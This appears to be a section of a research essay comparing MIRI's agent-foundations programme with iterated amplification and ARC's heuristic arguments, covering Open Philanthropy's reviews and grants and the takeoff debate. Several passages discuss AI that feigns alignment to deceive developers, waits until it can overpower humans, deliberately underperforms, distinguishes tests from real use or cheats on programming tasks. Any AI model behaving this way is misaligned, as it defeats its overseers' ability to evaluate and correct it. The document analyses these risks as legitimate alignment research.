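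Christiano and Dai also disagreed about what to do with a flawed ideal. Christiano expected that methods for inspecting opaque hypotheses, or testing them on difficult cases, would help with both Solomonoff induction and trained networks. Dai thought Solomonoff induction's problems showed that it was probably the wrong ideal, and that researchers should replace it rather than add safeguards. He took the same view of machine learning. He thought HRAD might give developers a reason to abandon opaque designs, whereas Christiano would always have to keep up with people who used them carelessly. Another participant thought both plans were very unlikely to succeed.

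The two sides were closer on what the first powerful AI should do. Yudkowsky had once proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer. By 2017 Soares was pleading with people not to try this with the first superhuman AI. He preferred to build the most limited system that could stabilise the world, then take plenty of time to decide about the future. Christiano wanted an AI that followed its user's short-term preferences, which would also leave the large questions for later. But Soares's plan requires a system capable enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, while Christiano's requires only a system that can match its competitors.

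The two programmes came closest to converging in ARC's work on heuristic arguments. This work tries to develop mathematical theory before powerful AI arrives, as MIRI wanted, and it concerns networks trained by gradient descent, as Christiano assumed. It also returns to logical uncertainty, since a network's average output follows from its weights but takes too long to calculate exactly. A logical inductor has to learn over time that a distant digit of pi has a 10 per cent chance of being a 7, whereas a heuristic argument would give the same figure at once, based on the assumption that the digits are unrelated. MIRI's leaders had given up on this kind of research by the time ARC produced these results, so the programmes converged only in subject matter, and too late to unite the two groups.

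The table compares the maturity of the two original programmes with that of ARC's theory.

| | HRAD | Iterated amplification | ARC's heuristic arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | A complete, principled description of how an AI should reason and decide | AI that people can train on work they can't judge unaided, at little extra cost | Explanations of trained networks that are good enough to estimate rare failures |
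| Best result | A computable method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims | A training loop that learned five algorithmic tasks without the true answers to the full problems | A precise conjecture, and a nearly complete explanation of a network with 32 parameters |
| Missing piece | A way to get from idealised agents to a system that someone could build | Proof that people can split up hard work, and a way to detect inner optimisers | Methods that work on trained networks of useful size |
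| Use in practice | None known | AI-assisted feedback, a simpler relative; no leading model known to use the full loop | None known |
| People working on it now | Independent researchers and small groups, with a little related work at MIRI | Mostly researchers on debate and other kinds of scalable oversight | A small team at ARC |

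## Which programme is easier to evaluate?

Anyone judging alignment research can ask whether it is correct, whether it is relevant to the powerful AI that people will build, and whether the finished programme would be enough to make that AI safe. HRAD does best on correctness. A mathematician can check the proof that a logical inductor exists, and a sound proof will remain valid whatever AI systems people build later. But the proof gives no reason to think that a powerful AI will resemble a logical inductor. Experiments on iterated amplification can show within weeks that an idea fails on today's models, which is useful, but somebody then has to extrapolate from those models to much more capable ones. No theorem or experiment has yet come close to establishing whether either programme would be enough to make powerful AI safe.

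Open Philanthropy had to answer these questions about MIRI in 2016, when it was deciding how much money to give.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five, all from HRAD. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about systems that reason about themselves. The reviewers were four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI hadn't yet written up one of the results, logical induction, so it presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey.

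The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

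A paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar was the main exception on quality, and it shows that correct work can have doubtful relevance. Their software lets a logical system approve a checker of its own proofs, which can approve another checker, and so on to any chosen depth. Each extra level requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large sets. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser said it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. They expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and a system that doesn't rely on proofs may never meet the obstacle that the software gets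 around.

Even correctness was not always easy to establish. Another paper described a way to make predictions when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays. An outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem and could not confirm that it was valid, but suspected it could be repaired. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor supplied the missing steps. The reviewer also asked why the paper left out the simplest standard method. Soares answered that this method fails on an example in the paper, although the paper explicitly discussed only a modified version of the method, so readers had to work out the failure themselves.

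Relevance left more room for disagreement. One reviewer complained that an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements took doubly exponential time, which means roughly 2^(2^*n*) steps for an input of size *n*. That is about 4 billion steps when *n* is 5 and 18 billion billion when *n* is 6. The reviewer was comparing the algorithm with a program somebody could use. Soares replied that existing ideals such as Solomonoff induction cannot be computed at all, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress.

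One of the advisers gave an example of the sort of research they would rather see. Q-learning, the method for learning how valuable each action is, tends to be too optimistic. Suppose two actions are both really worth 0, and the system's estimate of each is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. At least one estimate will be +1 three times out of four, so the higher of the two will on average be

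0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5

A later method, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the average is the correct value, 0. Researchers had added double Q-learning to modern systems and seen them improve. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but he expected the machine learning community to do it anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on problems that others would neglect.

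### Could the reviewers have recognised progress?

Soares recorded his predictions before the reviews came in. He gave the paper with the doubly exponential algorithm a 60 per cent chance of an outside reviewer finding it mediocre, and 20 per cent each for good and bad. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good outside review, and he was wrong. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

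MIRI had also predicted that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the poor reviews are weak evidence. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 90 per cent of the time if MIRI had made little progress and 80 per cent of the time if it had made substantial progress. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should lower their estimate of the chance of substantial progress only from 50 to 47 per cent after a bad review. The drawback for MIRI is that outsiders then have few other ways to find out if the research is failing.

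Eliezer Yudkowsky expected reviewers to miss progress because he thought it consisted mainly of conceptual clarity. He thought the techniques people eventually used would have cores so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that," and he took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". His example of progress was the AI off switch, which people used to joke might be dangerous to hold. Stuart Armstrong then proposed "utility indifference", a way to design an AI so that it has no preference about whether someone switches it off. The proposal didn't work, but Yudkowsky counted it as a lot of progress because it turned a joke into a problem that people could try to solve.

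This is a plausible account of how a new subject develops, but it makes evaluation very hard. If a difficult proof can be a sign of confusion and a failed proposal can be progress, an outsider can't judge any of MIRI's results without sharing its sense of which problems matter.

The reviews were also limited because even better reviewers could not have known what the two papers on logical uncertainty would lead to. Soares agreed that neither paper, the one on delayed answers or the one with the doubly exponential algorithm, was especially compelling by itself. MIRI cared about them because one method respected logical relationships, the other learned statistical patterns, and the obvious ways of doing each were incompatible. MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

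The advisers were not neutral, either, since Christiano and Amodei published the main paper on iterated amplification two years later. But rivalry doesn't explain the verdict, because Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work.

### What the money measured

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for the following year, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought a case could be made for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

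Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since at least 2001, when very few others were, and had helped or inspired other researchers. Its staff had also put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own judgement, because so few people were clearly qualified to assess the work. The size of the grant is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the theorems.

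In 2017 Dewey estimated about a 25 per cent chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems. He also estimated that mature HRAD had about a 20 per cent chance of helping significantly if people did relatively little other alignment work, and about a 10 per cent chance once he allowed for other work. He thought the 10 per cent figure should guide decisions.

These figures fit together, though Dewey did not calculate them from one another. A theory that doesn't apply to a system can hardly help anyone align it, so the 20 per cent should not be higher than the 25. The drop from 20 to 10 suggests that in about half the cases where mature HRAD would have helped, he expected other research to provide the same help. The last two figures assume that HRAD becomes mature, so none of the figures is the chance that it will succeed. If it had a one in three chance of maturing in time, the overall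 chance of significant help would be about 3 per cent.

Ten per cent was still enough for Dewey to be excited about funding some HRAD work. Few other funders or AI researchers were likely to support HRAD, so a grant would make more difference to it. MIRI could also expand as soon as it had the money, whereas most technical safety work also needed a lot of staff time. He wanted enough people working on HRAD to find out whether he was wrong.

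He preferred other grants mainly because he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. HRAD was much less useful for this because it had attracted little support among AI researchers. He thought MIRI was about the right size, and was ambivalent about paying for it to do more HRAD.

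Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support later that year. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach.

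Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research because of the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. That is compatible with Dewey's 10 per cent. The new review was much stronger evidence of MIRI's ability to produce excellent mathematics than of the mathematics' value for AI safety.

### How much should researchers' lack of interest count?

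Dewey treated the shortage of advocates as evidence against HRAD. He expected a reasonable number of AI researchers to recognise good basic science, even in an unfamiliar style. He also thought they would have found HRAD more interesting if it applied to systems like today's.

Researchers might have ignored MIRI for social reasons, since it worked outside universities, wrote in an unusual way and, in Open Philanthropy's view, could be undiplomatic. Dewey did not think this explained everything, because academics had taken up other topics that MIRI had promoted, including corrigibility, and Stuart Russell had made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work. The outside reviewers had also summarised the HRAD papers accurately and praised some of them, which suggests they were not simply prejudiced.

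But Dewey knew of a case where the same reasoning gave him the wrong answer. He was pretty sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet it had won far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication rather than to the quality of the work.

He didn't draw the same conclusion about HRAD, because the evidence was different. He thought well of the decision theory mainly because of the judgement of the very few philosophers who had studied it seriously. He knew of no similar group of AI researchers who had studied HRAD and come away impressed. The favourable review of logical induction partly filled this gap, but it came from only one person.

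Dewey was right to count machine learning researchers' lack of interest against HRAD, because they are good judges of whether a theory helps with the systems they build. But they know much less about whether the first dangerous AI will resemble those systems, and Dewey's remaining hope for HRAD rested largely on the possibility that it will not.

### Can weaker systems teach us enough?

Dewey expected that if developers failed to foresee problems for lack of theory, some of those problems would show up early, in systems too weak to cause a disaster, and researchers could then notice what was missing. He accepted that other failures would not appear early, such as an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to overpower humans. His preference for learning from experiments therefore depends partly on how AI progresses.

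People usually discuss this as a question about "takeoff", the transition to AI that transforms the world. In a slow takeoff, each advance adds a little capability and many companies put it to use before the next one arrives. Researchers then have some time to study systems similar to the dangerous ones. In a fast takeoff, capability jumps, and the first dangerous system may have abilities that no earlier system had. "Slow" and "fast" describe how abruptly capability grows, and neither implies that powerful AI is a long way off.

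Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic case in a long list published in 2022. He accepted that people can learn a great deal from weak systems, but argued that they have to get alignment right on the first try with a system that could kill everyone. He also argued that at some level of capability, an AI may start to look more aligned than it is in order to deceive its developers. If we know nothing about when this happens relative to other alignment problems, our best guess is that it happens about halfway through them, so about half the problems would first appear in systems that might already be hiding them.

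Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky thought they would have to predict every important problem, reproduce it in the right form and find a solution that still worked in a far more capable system. He also expected capability to rise quickly at some point, causing many safeguards to fail at about the same time.

In a reply the same year, Christiano agreed that solving a scientific problem without learning from failures is incredibly hard, but he expected researchers to learn a lot about alignment by trial and error. He doubted that AI systems would conceal their abilities while they waited for a chance to cause trouble. Developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, which he thought should weed out any that hold back. He also thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment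 research too.

In her review of Christiano's reply, Vanessa Kosoy found gaps in both arguments. She argued that training prevents a system from deliberately underperforming only on tasks where developers have plenty of data. A system trained on programming could still fail deliberately at a task with little data, such as judging whether an alignment proposal is sound. AI research might also speed up much more than alignment research, because its success criteria are easier to specify formally. More generally, she objected that experiments are especially valuable when people can use a solid theory to judge how far the results extend, and alignment has no such theory.

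Kosoy also explained how progress could be smooth and still take people by surprise. Christiano had earlier described AI progress with a hyperbola, a curve that rises slowly at first and then shoots towards infinity at a definite date. Kosoy suggested taking the higher of two such curves. One represents AI that helps with research in ordinary ways, and the other represents AI that is designed from the start to improve itself. With some made-up numbers, capability after *t* years might be

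the larger of 20 ÷ (20 − *t*) and 1 ÷ (10.5 − *t*)

The first curve is higher for ten years, and anyone who extrapolates from it will expect the explosion in year 20. At year 10 both curves equal 2, so the level of capability doesn't jump. But the rate of improvement rises from 0.2 to 4 a year, and the explosion comes at year 10.5, only six months after the curves meet. Past trends can't rule out a real second curve, because its existence depends on algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

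Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about a similar point in late 2021. Shah expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb that gradually became less shallow, until they amounted to the kind of long-range planning that worried them both. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from a collection of such rules to a system that really plans.

Progress up to 2026 has looked more like the slow version. Companies have released a long series of models and deployed them widely while building the next ones. They have also found unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks, and partly corrected it. Christiano predicted this kind of learning, and a theory that weaker systems give no useful warnings would now look wrong.

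Yudkowsky's theory was more complex than that, and some evidence favours him. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative. The rapid progress of Anthropic's research agents in 2026 supports Kosoy's point about measurable success, because it depended on a server that could score every idea.

A commenter on Kosoy's review argued that steady progress before AI can do research by itself tells us little about what happens afterwards. Progress so far has depended on hardware and investment, which change slowly. An AI that could do research by itself would think much faster than people, but this advantage would matter only once it no longer had to wait for them. If so, the record up to 2026 supports learning from experiments for now, but doesn't show that people can rely on it through the most dangerous period.

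Yudkowsky also replied to Kosoy, rejecting her suggestion that he wanted to solve the problem on paper. He expected both theory and experiments on weak systems to fail. The dispute over takeoff is therefore a poor argument for HRAD. If weaker systems turn out to be a bad guide to stronger ones, iterated amplification becomes riskier, but MIRI's theorems don't become more relevant.

### Three grades of guarantee

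In the discussion of riceissa's post about the case for HRAD, Kosoy suggested classifying theoretical work by the safety guarantee it could lead to. She described three plans, from the strongest and hardest to the weakest and easiest.

| Plan | What researchers would have | Her comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | A mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm satisfies the definition, or at least solid theoretical and experimental evidence | Cryptography |
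| B | A mathematical definition of alignment, an impractical algorithm that provably satisfies it, and good reasons to think a practical algorithm is just as aligned | Q-learning and deep Q-learning |
| C | Rigorous models of every possible way to fail, and good reasons to think a particular algorithm avoids them | The theory of overfitting |

Overfitting happens when a system fits its training examples without learning a rule that works on new ones. Theorists measure how easily this can happen with the "VC dimension", the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "everything to the right of this mark is a yes" can label a single point either way, but they can't label the left of two points yes and the right one no, so their VC dimension is 1. Researchers often can't calculate such numbers for a real network, but the concept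 still helps them reason about overfitting. Plan C would provide similar concepts for reasoning about the ways an AI can become dangerous.

Kosoy thought a sane civilisation would not build AGI until it could carry out Plan A. In practice, she would use the best plan available by the time competing projects became too dangerous to ignore. Both Plan A and Plan B require a mathematical definition of alignment with human beings, and a commenter could barely see how anyone could produce one.

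Shah thought HRAD didn't contribute directly to any of the three plans. Kosoy saw more of a connection, because an AI might need a theory of counterfactuals to translate between its user's point of view and its own. But even a perfect theory of logical uncertainty would not include a definition of alignment, so HRAD's best theorem is at most one part of a solution to alignment.

Iterated amplification looks rather like Plan B. The impractical ideal is HCH, an endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, and the trained model is supposed to resemble it. But nobody has proved that HCH is aligned, or defined alignment precisely enough to try, and the model might not resemble HCH if it contains an inner optimiser. The training and auditing that companies do today doesn't yet reach Plan C, because nobody has a list of all the ways a powerful model could fail.

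### Results that would count for or against each programme

Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky for impressive predictions that his theory of goal-directed reasoning had made in advance. Ngo wanted to know whether the theory was precise or only an evocative metaphor, like the investor George Soros's theory of "reflexivity". Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. Newton's theory of gravity predicted where astronomers would find Neptune, but nobody expects such a prediction from probability theory or calculus. With those, we ask whether something in the world fits the mathematics closely enough for us to use it.

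Yudkowsky was right that a piece of mathematics does not have to predict anything by itself. But his alternative is also a test, and HRAD has yet to pass it. Somebody would have to show that a trained network behaves enough like one of MIRI's idealised agents for the theorems to be useful in understanding it. Dewey thought that trying to apply these idealised descriptions to real systems would be very informative, and was the most likely way for him to become more confident in HRAD. One good result would be a theorem that leads researchers to a fault in a leading model that ordinary testing had missed. Another would be a version of logical induction that gives useful guarantees within a known amount of computing time.

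It is harder to say what would count against HRAD. If several capable teams seriously tried to apply it to trained networks and learned nothing, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't help with current AI, but its defenders could still say that the first dangerous systems will be different. Dewey took this possibility seriously but admitted he didn't know how to get much evidence about it.

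Failed attempts at theory are also hard to interpret. MIRI failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down. Yudkowsky cited this as evidence that corrigibility is extremely difficult. Christiano considered it weak evidence, because a small organisation like MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. In 2016 Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of successes and failures. That record now includes logical induction and the failed attempt to replace gradient descent.

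Amplification is easier to test because researchers can build a small version and see whether it fails. They could choose questions that experts can answer but the overseers cannot, have people split them up, train a model on the results and repeat. The method would gain support if the answers kept improving over many rounds and the overseers kept catching deliberately hidden flaws. Evidence against it would include improvement that stopped after two or three rounds however people split the questions, or overseers missing more flaws as the model became more capable.

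A good result could also be quite precise. If overseers really missed 1 per cent of hidden flaws, the chance that they would catch 300 in a row would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A team that caught all 300 planted flaws could be fairly confident that its true miss rate was below 1 per cent. But this applies only to flaws like the planted ones, in models like the one tested. A more capable model might hide a flaw in a way that none of the researchers had thought of.
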